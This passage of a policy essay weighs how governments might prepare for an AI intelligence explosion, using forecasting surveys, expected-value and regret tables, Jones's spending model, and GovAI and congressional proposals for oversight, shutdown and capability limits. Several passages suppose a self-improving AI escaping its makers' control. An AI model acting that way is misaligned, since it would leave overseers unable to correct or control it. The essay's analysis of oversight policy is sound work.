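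Now suppose that forecasters convince both governments that whoever reaches superintelligence first will dominate the world. Racing against a careful rival is worth, say, 6 instead of 3. Racing becomes the better choice whatever the rival does, so trust is no longer enough and the countries would need an agreement they could enforce. President Trump makes this kind of argument when he says that slowing down would give China an advantage. The argument would be reasonable if a small lead brought lasting dominance, but the evidence for that is weak.

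Keeping quiet would be a poor remedy, because a true warning can also prevent a disaster. The effect depends on how people describe what the winner gets. If governments believed that the first self-improving AI would escape its makers' control, winning the race would be worth less than 4, and they would have a reason to be careful again. Anthropic's share filing and the Center for AI Safety's statement both predict that AI will improve itself, but the filing describes this as a competitive advantage and the statement as a danger to everyone.

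## Weighing speculative and present effects by probability and cost

A government with $10 billion to spend on AI could prepare for an intelligence explosion or help people AI already harms. Economists usually compare such options by expected value, which they calculate by multiplying each outcome's value by its probability and adding the results. By this measure, a one in ten chance of saving $100 billion is worth as much as a certain saving of $10 billion. Roache's standard for speculative ethics requires this kind of calculation, which is impossible without a probability for each outcome.

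### A programme that pays above 8.3%

The programme in this example is invented, and so are its figures. Suppose that an intelligence explosion would cost a country $12 trillion in crises and lost income. A $10 billion programme of training, monitoring and emergency planning would cut that loss by 1%, or $120 billion. If no explosion happened, the programme would achieve nothing. So:

expected benefit = probability of an explosion × $120 billion

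Suppose also that the government could spend the same $10 billion on fighting fraud that uses AI, and that this would certainly return $20 billion.

| Probability of an explosion | Expected benefit of preparing | Worth its $10 billion cost? | Better than fighting fraud? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | $2.4 billion | No | No |
| 8.3% | $10 billion | Breaks even | No |
| 12% | $14.4 billion | Yes | No |
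| 16.7% | $20 billion | Yes | Equal |
| 20% | $24 billion | Yes | Yes |

Someone who puts the probability at 12% should think preparation is worth the money but still fight fraud first. If the government can borrow another $10 billion, it should do both. The conflict between present and speculative effects is therefore greatest when the budget is fixed and the probability is high enough to justify preparation but too low to put it ahead of fighting fraud.

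The other figures matter as much as the probability of an explosion. If preparation cut the loss by only 0.5%, the break-even probability would rise from 8.3% to 16.7%. If an explosion led to the $12 trillion loss only one time in ten, the break-even probability would be 83%. So two people who agree on the chance of an explosion can still disagree about the programme if one doubts that society would change so much or that planning would help.

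### Asking the researchers

The best-known estimates come from AI Impacts, a research group that has surveyed researchers who have published at leading AI venues four times since 2016. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) describes the 2023 survey, which had 2,778 participants. AI Impacts ran the latest survey in December 2024 but did not publish it until September 2026. *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), an article on the Hungarian news site Portfolio, reports that the group wrote to 19,874 addresses, received 2,052 replies and analysed 1,580.

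The median researcher gave a 10% chance that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power, up from 5% a year earlier. The mean was higher, at 18.3%, because a minority gave very high answers. When AI Impacts combined three versions of the question, about a quarter of researchers put the chance at 25% or more.

The researchers were estimating the probability of extinction or a permanent loss of power, and an intelligence explosion could happen without either. If their answers were probabilities of an explosion, the choice between median and mean could change which task comes first in the invented case. The median would justify preparing, but not ahead of fighting fraud, while the mean would justify putting preparation first. Someone who thinks each researcher is equally likely to be right would naturally use the mean, and someone who distrusts extreme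 answers would use the median.

Their answers also depend heavily on wording. When AI Impacts asked when machines would do every task better and more cheaply than people, the median answer was 2042, down from 2061 in the 2016 survey and 2047 in the 2023 one. But the median was 2098 when it asked when it would be possible to automate every occupation. The two questions sound almost equivalent, and AI Impacts says it is unclear why the answers are 56 years apart. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of forecasting methods, notes an even wider gap in the 2023 survey. It adds that experts have no track record of predicting AGI, so nobody can check how well calibrated they are.

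Estimates also depend on who is asked. The 2024 survey probably had too few researchers from the leading companies, which now publish less at the venues that AI Impacts draws on. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports that people attending an event on the subject at Harvard gave a median answer of between 40% and 60% to a similar question before it began. People who attend such an event are probably more worried than most. Field and colleagues' interviews with 25 researchers help to explain why experts disagree, but the sample is too small to estimate the probability.

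### Asking people with a record of good forecasts

Being an expert in AI doesn't necessarily make someone good at forecasting. "Superforecasters" are people who have predicted politics and world events with unusual accuracy, such as those who finished in the top 2% of a tournament run by an American intelligence agency. The Forecasting Research Institute, whose chief scientist is the psychologist Philip Tetlock, compares their forecasts with those of AI experts.

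In a pilot study with the institute, METR (2025) asked 8 experts on AI forecasting and 10 superforecasters how likely AI was to advance as much in some two-year period before 2029 as it had in the six years from 2018 to 2024, a threefold acceleration. The median expert gave this a 20% chance, and the median superforecaster 8%.

These two answers fall on either side of the break-even point in the invented example. If a threefold acceleration counted as an explosion, preparation would be worth $24 billion at the experts' probability, which is more than fighting fraud is worth, but $9.6 billion at the superforecasters' probability, which is less than preparation costs.

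METR also asked both groups to suppose that AI had outperformed human researchers on open-ended projects lasting a month. Their median estimates were then close, at 20.5% for experts and 18% for superforecasters. At either probability, preparation would rank ahead of fighting fraud. Better scores on day-long research tasks would have changed few participants' estimates, because many already expected them. A government that can't tell which group to believe can at least watch for AI outperforming researchers on month-long projects.

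That result would settle only part of the argument. METR asked about four extreme events, including a doubling or halving of the world's energy consumption in one year and disasters on the scale of Covid. The experts' median probability was above 18% for every event, while the superforecasters' was below 0.5%. A gap remained even when they supposed a threefold or tenfold acceleration. The experts generally took such an acceleration to mean AGI. Superforecasters were split on that, and expected physical barriers and human intervention to prevent the extreme effects. Narayanan and Kapoor have the same disagreement with people who expect an explosion, and it is more about diffusion than AI research.

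The pilot had only 18 participants, and their answers sometimes differed by several orders of magnitude, so it is weak evidence about the true probabilities but better evidence about where people disagree.

### The expert panel in 2026

The institute also runs a larger exercise, a series of monthly surveys that track the views of experts and the public (*The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, 2025).

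Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reports forecasts from April and May 2026. The median expert gave an 80% chance of AGI before 2100 and, if it came, expected it around 2050, while superforecasters expected it in 2047. The institute's demanding definition of AGI requires a commercial system that outperforms a professional in the top tenth at nearly all the non-physical work in every desk-based occupation, at no more than five times the cost.

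The panel also rated AI on a scale of technologies devised by the forecaster Nate Silver. On average, experts gave a 35% chance that by 2040 AI would rank with electricity, as a technology of the century, and the same chance that it would reach one of the two levels above, which include agriculture and the rise of humans. The experts therefore considered electricity's level, the comparison preferred by people who see AI as a normal technology, the most likely single outcome, but thought AI was just as likely to rank higher.

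In May and June, the panel considered disasters. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* gives the median expert's probability that AI would directly cause the deaths of more than a tenth of all people within five years.

| Catastrophe by | If AI progress is slow | If AI progress is rapid |
|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 0.08% | 1% |
| 2050 | 1% | 5% |
| 2100 | 2% | 10% |

Under slow progress, AI in 2030 is a capable assistant, while under rapid progress it matches or beats the best people at mental and physical work. In these forecasts, a catastrophe is about five times as likely under rapid progress, because people would have less time to adapt. But even the 2% chance this century under slow progress is large for an event that could kill 800 million people, so someone who rules out an intelligence explosion could accept the panel's figures and still want some preparation.

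Superforecasters sometimes rate the risks of AI higher than experts do. They gave a 70% chance that AI would cause an event with at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage by 2050, while experts gave 62% and the public 35%. Forecasters most often expected cyberattacks and errors in critical infrastructure. Disasters of this size fall between present harms and an intelligence explosion, and work on either could help prevent them.

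The panel's forecasts for cybercrime also link the two. The median expert expected losses reported to the FBI to reach $46 billion in 2031 with slow AI progress and $70 billion, or 52% more, with rapid progress. So a programme against fraud would also be worth more if AI advanced quickly. If an explosion raised the programme's return by the same 52%, the probability at which preparation becomes the better choice would rise from 16.7% to 18.2%, a small change in favour of the present-day programme.

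Some of the panel's figures are easy to misread. The question about AGI asked whether most panellists would one day agree that it existed, so the answers are predictions about opinion. The discussion below the Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP* shows that the institute corrected its launch report after readers pointed out a mistake over another question of this kind.

### How earlier forecasts fared

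Forecasters have recently been too cautious about what AI could do. Benjamin Todd, a writer on AI who sits on the panel, scored 18 months of predictions, including his own, in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (2026). He found that superforecasters and the public had underestimated progress most, experts had underestimated it less, and company leaders had been a little too optimistic. The table combines some of Todd's examples with the institute's own.

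| Forecast | What people expected | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Score on a hard programming test (median expert) | 14% in 2026, 33% by the end of 2030 | 33% shortly after the survey closed in December 2025 |
| Longest software task that AI completes 80% of the time (median expert) | 3.4 hours by the end of 2026 | 3.1 hours by 8 May 2026 |
| Combined annual revenue rate of OpenAI and Anthropic (superforecasters) | $90 billion by the end of 2026 | $100 billion by July 2026 |
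| AI solves a famous open problem in mathematics (median AI researcher) | About 2054 | September 2026 |
| Large effects on GDP and employment (most forecasters) | None yet | None yet |

Some of these forecasting errors are less dramatic than they look. A reader of Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* pointed out that the 33% on the programming test meant five problems out of 15. But the mathematics forecast was wrong by nearly three decades, and even people who followed the field closely did badly. Todd, for example, had given a famous problem a 7% chance of being solved by AI by the end of 2027.

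The last row supports the sceptics. Forecasters underestimated AI systems but were roughly right about the economy, as Narayanan and Kapoor would expect. Their essay offers a possible reason for the difference. A forecasting question needs an outcome that nobody can dispute, so people tend to ask about narrow skills. Users of the forecasting site Metaculus, for example, gave a 95% chance of "human-machine intelligence parity" by 2040, but the question defined parity by exams in mathematics, physics and computer science. The errors in the table are a good reason to raise estimates of how fast AI will improve, but a much weaker reason to expect larger social effects from each improvement.

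Experts also did better than superforecasters in an older comparison. Longterm Wiki's *Forecasting Research Institute* reports that in the institute's forecasting tournament, superforecasters had given an average probability of 9.7% to advances in AI that later happened, while experts had given 24.6%. The evidence would be stronger with the same figures for advances that did not happen, because a forecaster who gives every advance a high probability will score well on the ones that did.

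Recent forecasts of an intelligence explosion have also moved back and forth. *AI 2027*, a scenario published in 2025, had AI doing its own research by 2027. Its writers later moved autonomous coding to the early 2030s and superintelligence to 2034, according to the Irish Examiner's *AI expert delays timeline for its possible destruction of humanity*. By November 2026, after METR's report on Anthropic, they had shortened their timelines again. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Quickly, There's No Time*, agreed with the direction of that change but put the chance of superintelligence that fully automates AI research in 2027 at somewhat under 50%. A budget that followed each revision would have cut the hypothetical programme and restored it within a year.

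### What Jones would spend

The economist Charles Jones has made the most careful attempt to turn such probabilities into a budget. In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (2025), he considers only the danger of mass death. Gilson (2026), writing for Stanford, describes the two ways Jones thinks this could happen: a malicious person could use a weapon such as an engineered virus, or a superintelligence could wipe people out, perhaps without malice. DT Next reports that Jones at first thought the question "too open-ended to be usefully addressed by standard economics".

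His basic calculation is short:

- American policymakers value a life at about $10 million when they decide what a safety measure is worth.
- Avoiding a 1% risk of death is therefore worth $100,000 per person, which is more than a year's GDP per head.
- If the risk is spread over 20 years, spending about 5% of GDP a year could be justified.

The last step depends on how much the spending reduces the risk. If it removed only a fifth of the risk, the same reasoning would support spending about 1% of GDP a year. Jones also built a full model. In most of the cases he tried, spending at least 1% of GDP a year is worthwhile even if future generations are given no weight. One percent of US GDP is about $300 billion a year, enough to fund thirty of the hypothetical programmes.

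The best amount to spend on reducing the risk varies widely with the assumptions. In *Preventing the Terminator scenario*, an investor's commentary on the model, Klement puts the main result at about four times what the US government spends on defence. Halving the assumed risk lowers this to 8.3% of GDP a year. The amount is 5.9% if spending removes 20% of the risk instead of half, and 29.5% if future generations count.

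Jones also compares AI with Covid, which supports a much smaller budget than the value he puts on a life does. The United States gave up about 4% of GDP to address a mortality risk of about 0.3%. At the same rate, a 1% risk would justify giving up about 13% of one year's GDP, or 0.7% a year for two decades, less than a seventh of the 5% above. The gap may exist because Covid mostly killed older people, who had fewer years to lose, or because governments don't actually spend $10 million to save a life when the total bill is this large.

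The model's weakest inputs are the probability of disaster and the effect of safety spending. Jones takes the probability from experts like those AI Impacts surveyed. There is almost no evidence about the effect of spending, since nobody has ever spent $300 billion a year on making AI safe. But even a sceptic who puts the risk at 0.01% and assumes the spending works would get a budget of 0.05% of GDP from the basic calculation, or about $15 billion a year in the United States.

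### Numbers without a reference class

Narayanan and Kapoor reject this use of probabilities. In their essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, they argue that a sound estimate needs either a reference class of similar past events, such as the car accidents an insurer counts, or a precise model, such as the one a poker player uses to calculate odds. They argue that AI catastrophe has neither, so estimates of its probability are only personal judgements, which often differ by orders of magnitude.

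The gap between "over 18%" and "under 0.5%" in METR's pilot is an example of the spread they mean. Some people who give estimates partly agree with them. International Business Times Australia's *Five Leading AI Experts Warn Superintelligence Could Kill Humans* quotes Geoffrey Hinton telling the BBC that "nobody knows how to estimate" the chance of AI killing everyone within a decade, but that 10% seemed reasonable.

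The objection is stronger for extinction than for an intelligence explosion. Forethought's model of the software loop at least uses past data, though the estimates of r vary so much that its odds of about 50% depend largely on judgement.

The usual reply is that any decision implies a probability, so refusing to give one does not avoid the problem. A government that turns down the invented programme because nobody can estimate the chance of an explosion acts as though the chance were below 8.3%, and one that funds it acts as though the chance were higher. Stating the number at least lets others criticise it and lets the government revise it when new evidence arrives.

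This reply is right that inaction is also a choice. But the government may have turned the programme down because it doubted that preparation would cut the loss by 1%, so we can infer little from its decision about how likely it thought an explosion was. Narayanan and Kapoor also favour action, preferring measures that help whichever forecast is right. A government can choose some of these without agreeing on a probability.

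They also point out that policies can backfire. Limiting powerful AI to a few companies, for example, might prevent some disasters but cause others by concentrating power. Suppose the invented programme had a 60% chance of cutting the loss by 1% and a 40% chance of increasing it by 1%. On average it would cut the loss by only 0.2%, and it would break even only if the chance of an explosion were 42%. If the programme were as likely to hurt as to help, it would not be justified however likely an explosion was.

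Another of their objections, about legitimacy, is that a liberal state should not restrict people's freedom because of a controversial belief that reasonable people can reject. They add that nobody knows how to quantify the harm of breaking this principle. The objection applies much more to compulsory licences for developing AI models than to a programme of training and monitoring. A government could therefore spend money on the basis of a rough probability but demand better evidence before banning anything.

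Better forecasters might narrow the range of estimates. A year before writing *Tetlock Among the Machines*, de Neufville (2026) doubted that AI could compete with the best human forecasters, but the article says it is close. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* goes further and says that AI forecasters equal or beat top humans on ordinary questions, such as who will win an election. But a government deciding whether to prepare needs to know how much preparing would reduce the loss, which is a conditional question. When the Forecasting Research Institute tested AI systems on conditional questions about a year earlier, they did significantly worse than on ordinary ones, and specialists think they are still behind the best people.

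### What a later loss is worth today

The invented example has so far valued future and present money equally. Economists usually discount future money, counting a dollar later as worth less than a dollar now. At a discount rate of 3% a year, $120 billion saved in 20 years is worth about $66 billion today. The table shows how probable an explosion would have to be for the $10 billion programme to break even.

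| Discount rate | Loss in 10 years | Loss in 20 years | Loss in 50 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 8.3% | 8.3% | 8.3% |
| 1% | 9.2% | 10.2% | 13.7% |
| 3% | 11.2% | 15.1% | 36.5% |
| 5% | 13.6% | 22.1% | 95.6% |

The discount rate makes only a moderate difference to the weight of a loss ten years away, but for a loss 50 years away it can be enough to determine whether planning is worthwhile. The argument about discounting therefore matters to people who expect AGI around 2050, while those who expect an intelligence explosion soon can mostly ignore it.

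Part of the discount rate reflects impatience, and part reflects the expectation that people will be richer later and so need each extra dollar less. A standard formula adds the two:

discount rate = impatience + (growth in income × how quickly extra money loses its value)

With impatience at 1%, growth at 2% and the last term equal to 1, the discount rate is 3%. An intelligence explosion makes this formula hard to apply. If everyone's income grew by 20% a year, the rate would be 21%, and saving money for people that rich would hardly matter. If the explosion instead left most people with incomes that shrank by 2% a year, the rate would be −1%, and a dollar saved for them would be worth more than a dollar now. Total output could rise sharply in both cases, so the right rate depends on who receives the income, which is one of the worries of people who want to plan.

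Discounting is more controversial when the losses are lives. At 3% a year, one death today counts as much as 19 deaths a century from now. Many philosophers regard this as indefensible, since a person born later suffers no less. They would accept a discount for the chance that future people never exist, or for monetary losses if people will be richer by then, but they wouldn't discount a loss just because it comes later.

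### Very small chances of enormous losses

If future lives count as much as present ones, future people can outweigh everyone alive today. Suppose that a $10 billion project would reduce the chance of human extinction by one in a billion. With 8 billion people alive, it would save eight lives on average, far fewer than the 1,000 needed to meet a standard of $10 million per life saved. Now suppose that humanity would otherwise survive long enough for another 10 million billion people to live. Counting them, the project would save 10 million lives on average, 10,000 times as many as the standard requires.

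By this reasoning, a government should neglect almost any present harm for the slightest reduction in the risk of extinction. Carl Shulman and Elliott Thornley see this as a reason for democratic governments not to base policy on the argument from future generations. They accept that the argument would justify extreme sacrifices by people alive today, but they think governments do not need it, because ordinary cost-benefit analysis, which counts the present generation, already supports spending much more on preventing catastrophes.

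If the United States counted only its own 340 million people, at $10 million each, the invented project's $10 billion would be well spent if it reduced the risk of extinction by one in 340,000. That is a small reduction, though nearly 3,000 times larger than one in a billion. Narayanan and Kapoor would ask how anyone could tell a programme that reduces the risk by this much from one that does nothing.

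If a government ignored every probability below a threshold such as one in a million, its decisions would depend on how its analysts divided up the risks. If a disaster with a one in 10,000 chance could happen in 1,000 equally likely ways, each way would have a one in 10 million chance, and officials who examined them one at a time would ignore them all.

In most of the forecasts, the chance of an intelligence explosion is far higher than this. Even the superforecasters in METR's pilot gave a threefold acceleration an 8% chance, and people insure their houses against much less likely events. If any probability here is tiny, it is the chance that a particular programme would prevent extinction. Most of the survey questions are about how likely the disasters are, not how far $10 billion would reduce that likelihood.

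## Planning when the probabilities are disputed

A government that waits for experts to agree may wait too long. *Social Control of Technological Risks* describes this problem as Collingridge's dilemma. Early on, people know too little about a technology's risks to control them well, and by the time they know enough, those who benefit from the technology can obstruct control. Scholars have proposed several ways to act without first agreeing on how likely an intelligence explosion is.

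### Precautions that pay for themselves

The legal scholar Rubin (2020), in *Beneficial Precaution*, takes the position of a legislator who cannot follow the technical argument. Rubin defines the singularity as machines designing, building and operating other machines. Some specialists think this will happen soon, while others call it science fiction. Governments need do nothing if the sceptics are right, but if they are wrong and nobody has prepared, Rubin expects inequality to grow exponentially and much of the workforce to become unemployable, with enough disruption to destroy democracy.

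Rubin compares planning for the singularity to planning for climate change. Nordmann had praised governments for first asking whether the warming trend was real, but Rubin says technical specialists disagreed about climate change for about three decades. In those years governments could have built renewable energy, mass transit and intelligent buildings, which would have reduced the damage if the warnings were right and brought some benefit, or at worst a small loss, if they were wrong. For the singularity, Rubin proposes retraining unemployed people for service jobs, more money for the arts, and schools that prepare people for leisure as well as work.

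The invented $10 billion programme can illustrate the advantage of such measures. It achieved nothing without an explosion, so it needed an 8.3% chance of one to break even. If it also returned $9 billion whatever happened, the chance of an explosion would have to justify only the remaining $1 billion, and the break-even probability would fall to 1 ÷ 120, or about 0.8%. Someone who puts the probability at 2% and someone who puts it at 20% would disagree about the first programme but both support the second.

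Rubin's rule is also more definite than the usual precautionary principle, which the legal scholar Cass Sunstein, quoted by Ethics Unwrapped, calls "hopelessly vague" about how much precaution is enough. But it is not always clear in advance which measures satisfy the rule. Solar power cost far more than coal in the 1980s, so a legislator at the time might not have called the loss small. Retraining people for service jobs is useful in an ordinary recession, but not if machines take the service jobs too. And some dangers, such as a coup by robot soldiers, could not be prevented by pleasant measures such as funding orchestras.

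### Which way to move

People who agree about the probability may still want different things from a government. In *Public Policy and Superintelligent AI*, Bostrom, Dafoe and Flynn (2018) therefore ask how anyone's preferred policy, whatever it is, should change if superintelligence were coming, instead of arguing for one best policy. They call this a "vector field" approach, after the diagrams in which an arrow at each point shows a direction of movement.

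Their example is economic equality. People differ on how much weight states should give it today, but the special circumstances that superintelligence would bring should change everyone's weight by the same rule. Suppose the rule is to add two points on a ten-point scale. A libertarian who gives equality 2 points would move to 4, and a socialist who gives it 7 would move to 9. They would still be five points apart, but they would agree that equality should get more weight in those circumstances. The rule could also be more complicated, because some kinds of inequality might stop mattering while others became more important.

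Bostrom and colleagues admit that the method is useful only if the implications of superintelligence follow patterns across ideologies. If they differed for every ideology, the method would just produce a list of separate answers. They find patterns under four headings: efficiency, allocation, population and process. Under efficiency, for instance, they argue that almost everyone should put more weight than usual on safety research and on preventing races in which developers skip precautions. They exclude advice that nobody would want everyone to follow. For example, superintelligence might give two rivals more reason to attack each other, but neither would welcome a general rule in favour of attacking.

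The method offers little to someone who doubts that superintelligence is coming. Bostrom and colleagues assume its arrival this century for the sake of argument, so the policy directions they recommend don't show how much someone who puts the chance at 5% should change now. These directions can also conflict. People who hope that superintelligence will cure their diseases have a reason to hurry, while the danger of destruction is a reason to go slowly. Bostrom and colleagues also suggest that, if countries seemed likely to fail disastrously at cooperating, it might be better to favour a path that gives one actor enough power to stabilise the world. Anyone worried about a small group seizing power would want to avoid that path.

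### Trying out a plan in a story

Scenario planners describe several futures and ask how a plan would fare in each, so they don't need to assign a probability to any of them. The economist Anton Korinek did this in 2023 for the International Monetary Fund's magazine, using three futures: AI develops much as earlier technologies did, AGI arrives in about 20 years, or AGI arrives in about five. A government could test Rubin's retraining programme against all three. The programme looks sensible in the first and might help for a while in the second, but in the third many people would finish their courses just as machines became able to do the jobs they had trained for.

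*AI 2027* tells one story in much more detail, with two endings. In one, companies keep racing and people lose control, and in the other, the companies slow down. The detail helps readers notice practical problems, such as which official would have to make a decision and how much time they would have. It also makes the story less likely to come true as written. If a scenario needs ten developments in a row, and each has a 90% chance once the earlier ones have happened, the whole sequence has about a 35% chance.

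Some of the same writers have since applied the method to a policy. Their roadmap *AI 2040* recommends ways to delay superintelligence and, as Lawfare's podcast *Scaling Laws* explains, uses a story to explore how the plan might work in practice, which they call "scenario scrutiny". Stories are more useful for this than for forecasting, because a plan that fails even in its supporters' own story needs more work.

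Narayanan and Kapoor refuse to write scenarios for 2035 or 2045, although people who favour *AI 2027* have pressed them to. In their guide to understanding AI as normal technology, they argue that such forecasts make sense only to people who already expect superintelligence, since in their own view the future depends on choices that institutions have yet to make. Daniel Kokotajlo's 2021 forecast of the years to 2026 gives their caution some support. Kokotajlo, who later co-wrote *AI 2027*, was remarkably accurate about the technology, but he mostly got even the direction of its social effects wrong, as he has conceded.

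This is a good reason not to build a policy on one scenario, but a weaker reason to do without scenarios altogether. Officials can rehearse a crisis using a plausible scenario even if it turns out to be wrong. They also need to recognise the crisis when it comes, which could be difficult. Toner and colleagues observe that some people see today's use of AI in AI research as the beginning of Good's intelligence explosion, while others see something more like the switch from machine code to modern programming languages. A scenario is therefore more useful if its writers specify which measurements would show that it has begun.

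### The choice a government would regret least

Narayanan and Kapoor think policymakers should prefer robust policies, meaning those that still help, or at least do no harm, if the assumptions behind them are wrong. One way to make this precise is minimax regret. Regret is how much worse a policy does than the best available policy would have done in the same circumstances. The rule is to choose the policy whose largest possible regret is smallest.

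Suppose that a government has three options, with the following invented results.

| Policy | Result if an explosion comes | Result if it does not | Regret if it comes | Regret if it does not | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Restrict access to the strongest models | −20 | −15 | 0 | 25 | 25 |
| Spread access to them | −60 | +10 | 40 | 0 | 40 |
| Early warning and emergency plans | −35 | +5 | 15 | 5 | 15 |

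Early warning is the preferred choice, although it is not the best policy in either case. A government that looked only at the worst possible result would restrict access instead, because the worst result of that policy is −20, compared with −35 and −60 for the others. That rule ignores how much the country would lose if the restrictions proved unnecessary.

Expected value favours early warning only for some probabilities. If p is the probability of an explosion, the three policies are worth:

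- restricting access: −15 − 5p
- spreading access: 10 − 70p
- early warning: 5 − 40p

Early warning is the best option when p is between one sixth (about 17%) and four sevenths (about 57%). Below that range spreading access is best, and above it restricting access is best. In METR's pilot study, the superforecasters gave a probability of 8% and the experts gave 20%, so the superforecasters should spread access and the experts should choose early warning. If both groups use minimax regret instead, they can agree on early warning without settling the probability.

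Oddly, adding an option that nobody following the rule would choose can change which of the other options wins. Suppose someone proposes a complete ban on advanced AI. It would prevent the losses from an explosion, scoring 0, but lose 60 points if none was coming. Its largest regret is 70, so a government following the rule would reject it. But the ban raises the best possible result in an explosion from −20 to 0. The largest regret of early warning therefore rises to 35, while that of restricting access stays at 25, so restricting access now wins. A lobbyist could exploit this by adding extreme proposals to the list.

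The rule also doesn't use probabilities, so early warning would still rank first if the chance of an explosion were one in a billion. And it relies on the results in the table, which are as open to dispute as the probabilities. If emergency plans worked less well, and early warning scored −45 in an explosion instead of −35, it would only tie with restricting access. But officials can investigate the quality of emergency plans, for example by running exercises, and they can't test the probability of an explosion that way.

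Research may also reduce the uncertainty. Narayanan and Kapoor compare the risk that AI will cause a catastrophe its makers did not intend to the asteroid YR4, which in early 2025 seemed to have a 2% chance of hitting the earth in 2032 until further measurements resolved the uncertainty. They think research might likewise show that the true risk from AI is zero. It might also show the opposite. With the invented figures and a 40% chance of an explosion, early warning averages −11 points, while a government that knew what was coming could pick the right policy each time and average −2. Certainty would therefore be worth nine points, so even partial knowledge could justify substantial spending on measurement.

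### Four kinds of resilience policy

Narayanan and Kapoor's main recommendation is resilience. In their essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, they divide resilience policies into four kinds.

| Policy | Examples | Effect if superintelligence comes |
|---|---|---|
| Protect the foundations of democracy | A free press, fair labour markets | Still helpful |
| Build the capacity to govern AI | Research on risks, transparency rules, technical experts in government, public understanding of AI | Still helpful |
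| Prepare specific defences | Early warning systems, incident reports, protection for whistleblowers, AI tools for people who defend software | Still helpful |
| Spread AI and control over it | Competition, open models that anyone can download, several regulators instead of one | May make it harder to control |

They call everything in the first three rows "no regret" because it would help whatever happens. They would also spread AI more widely, but cautiously, and want governments to be ready to change course.

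Narayanan and Kapoor think compromise fails on measures to spread AI. People who fear superintelligence want few organisations to have the strongest models, so that governments can watch them all. Narayanan and Kapoor consider this dangerous if AI is a normal technology, because it would concentrate economic power and give only researchers at a few companies the access needed to study the models' safety. And if thousands of products relied on one model, a flaw in it would affect them all, much as computer worms in the 2000s spread through the many machines that ran Microsoft Windows.

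A compromise between restricting and spreading access could be worse than restricting it, because a partial policy may not have a proportional effect. In the invented example, the midpoint between the two policies would score −40 in an explosion and −2.5 otherwise, with a largest regret of 20, less than that of either extreme. But if a government licensed ten companies instead of two, thieves would have more chances to steal a model, while small firms would still have no access. The scores might then be −55 and −10, with a largest regret of 35, higher than that of restricting access.

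Narayanan and Kapoor are right that mixing two policies can bring the drawbacks of both, but not every compromise has this problem. A company could give a new model to people who defend hospitals and banks a few weeks before releasing it to everyone. This would spread access and limit the danger.

Whether to restrict models at all depends largely on whether defences can keep up. Narayanan and Kapoor want to put defences where an attack would land rather than in the model. For example, a model asked to write a persuasive email cannot tell whether the user is a marketer or a criminal, but an email filter can look for signs of fraud. The September 2026 paper from GovAI suggests that this approach might fail against biological attacks. In software, attack and defence can both move at the speed of AI, but a virus spreads by itself while people have to manufacture a vaccine and give it to patients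 one at a time. The case for relying on these defences is therefore stronger for cyberattacks than for engineered diseases, although Narayanan and Kapoor would reply that governments can control the materials for a biological weapon more easily than the information needed to make one.

Restrictions may also achieve less than their supporters hope. GovAI cites an estimate from May 2026 that open models were only about four months behind the best closed ones. Restricting access to the leading companies' models might therefore delay the spread of similar capabilities by only about four months, unless governments also stopped open releases at home and abroad.

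### What GovAI recommends

Alan Chan, Christoph Winter and their co-authors wrote the GovAI paper for governments that take an intelligence explosion seriously but are unsure whether one will happen. The co-authors include Geoffrey Hinton and employees of OpenAI, Microsoft and Anthropic. Like MacAskill and Moorhouse, they want governments to prepare measures in advance and activate them as evidence emerges.

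Their first priority is to find out what is happening inside AI companies. They suggest making companies report how much of their research AI does, how quickly models improve, and who or what makes the important research decisions. Companies would also report how they divide spending among staff, computing power for experiments and computing power for AI workers, which would help economists estimate r. Existing reporting laws either cover companies' internal use of AI poorly or do not specify which figures to report. Auditors could work inside the companies, as resident inspectors from the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission do at nuclear power stations.

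The paper then proposes that governments develop ways of constraining an explosion. According to the summary on GovAI's website, these include a "speed limit on capabilities growth" and an option to shut down dangerous experiments. The paper also proposes keeping some automated research on isolated networks, developing tools to check whether companies and countries obey an agreement to slow down, and running war games. Finally, it recommends that governments prepare society for the effects with emergency plans, medical countermeasures, and safeguards to ensure that government AI obeys the law.

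Chan and his co-authors acknowledge that limits could delay medical and scientific advances, and that a government could abuse its powers by slowing research at every company except one it favours.

### The bills before Congress

Some of these ideas are now in draft legislation. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares three proposals before the US Congress in early December. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and give the government power to block dangerous models. The FRONTIER Act has no binding federal safety standards. The MONITOR Act would require approval before a company releases an advanced model. The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft and the only one with a Republican backer, would put government evaluators inside companies to test models before anyone uses them, even internally. It would also make developers liable for unintended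 actions that their models take against other people.

SAFE is the first of the bills to deal directly with self-improving AI. It would let the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a government body, require companies to set and keep to limits on how fast their models' capabilities grow, or on what goes into developing them. CAISI could also require a certain level of human oversight. Hashim and colleagues conclude that the bill could in effect ban fully automated AI research.

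Other proposals range more widely. *Legislation to control AI is promising, but we need the whole world* (Kyler, 2026) describes two bills. One would require developers to include a way to shut their systems down. The other, from Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar, would permanently ban superintelligence. Anthropic's draft bill would do much less. According to CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers*, it would let a judge suspend a model only if there were a foreseeable, imminent risk of the model causing more than $1 billion in damage or killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people.

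The table sorts GovAI's recommendations and the main provisions of the SAFE AI Act by how useful they would be with and without an intelligence explosion.

| Value | GovAI's recommendations | SAFE AI Act draft |
|---|---|---|
| Useful in both worlds | Reports on automated research; auditors in companies; isolated networks for risky tests; sharing information about incidents; medical countermeasures; law-abiding government AI; plans for job losses and cyberattacks | Evaluators in companies; safety standards; liability for unintended harm |
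| Useful only if an explosion comes | War games about an explosion; tools to verify an agreement to slow down; clear policies on deterring a rival's explosion | None |
| Harmful if it does not come | A speed limit on capabilities; pauses in automated research; treaties that slow AI progress | Limits on the growth of capabilities or on inputs; a ban on fully automated research |

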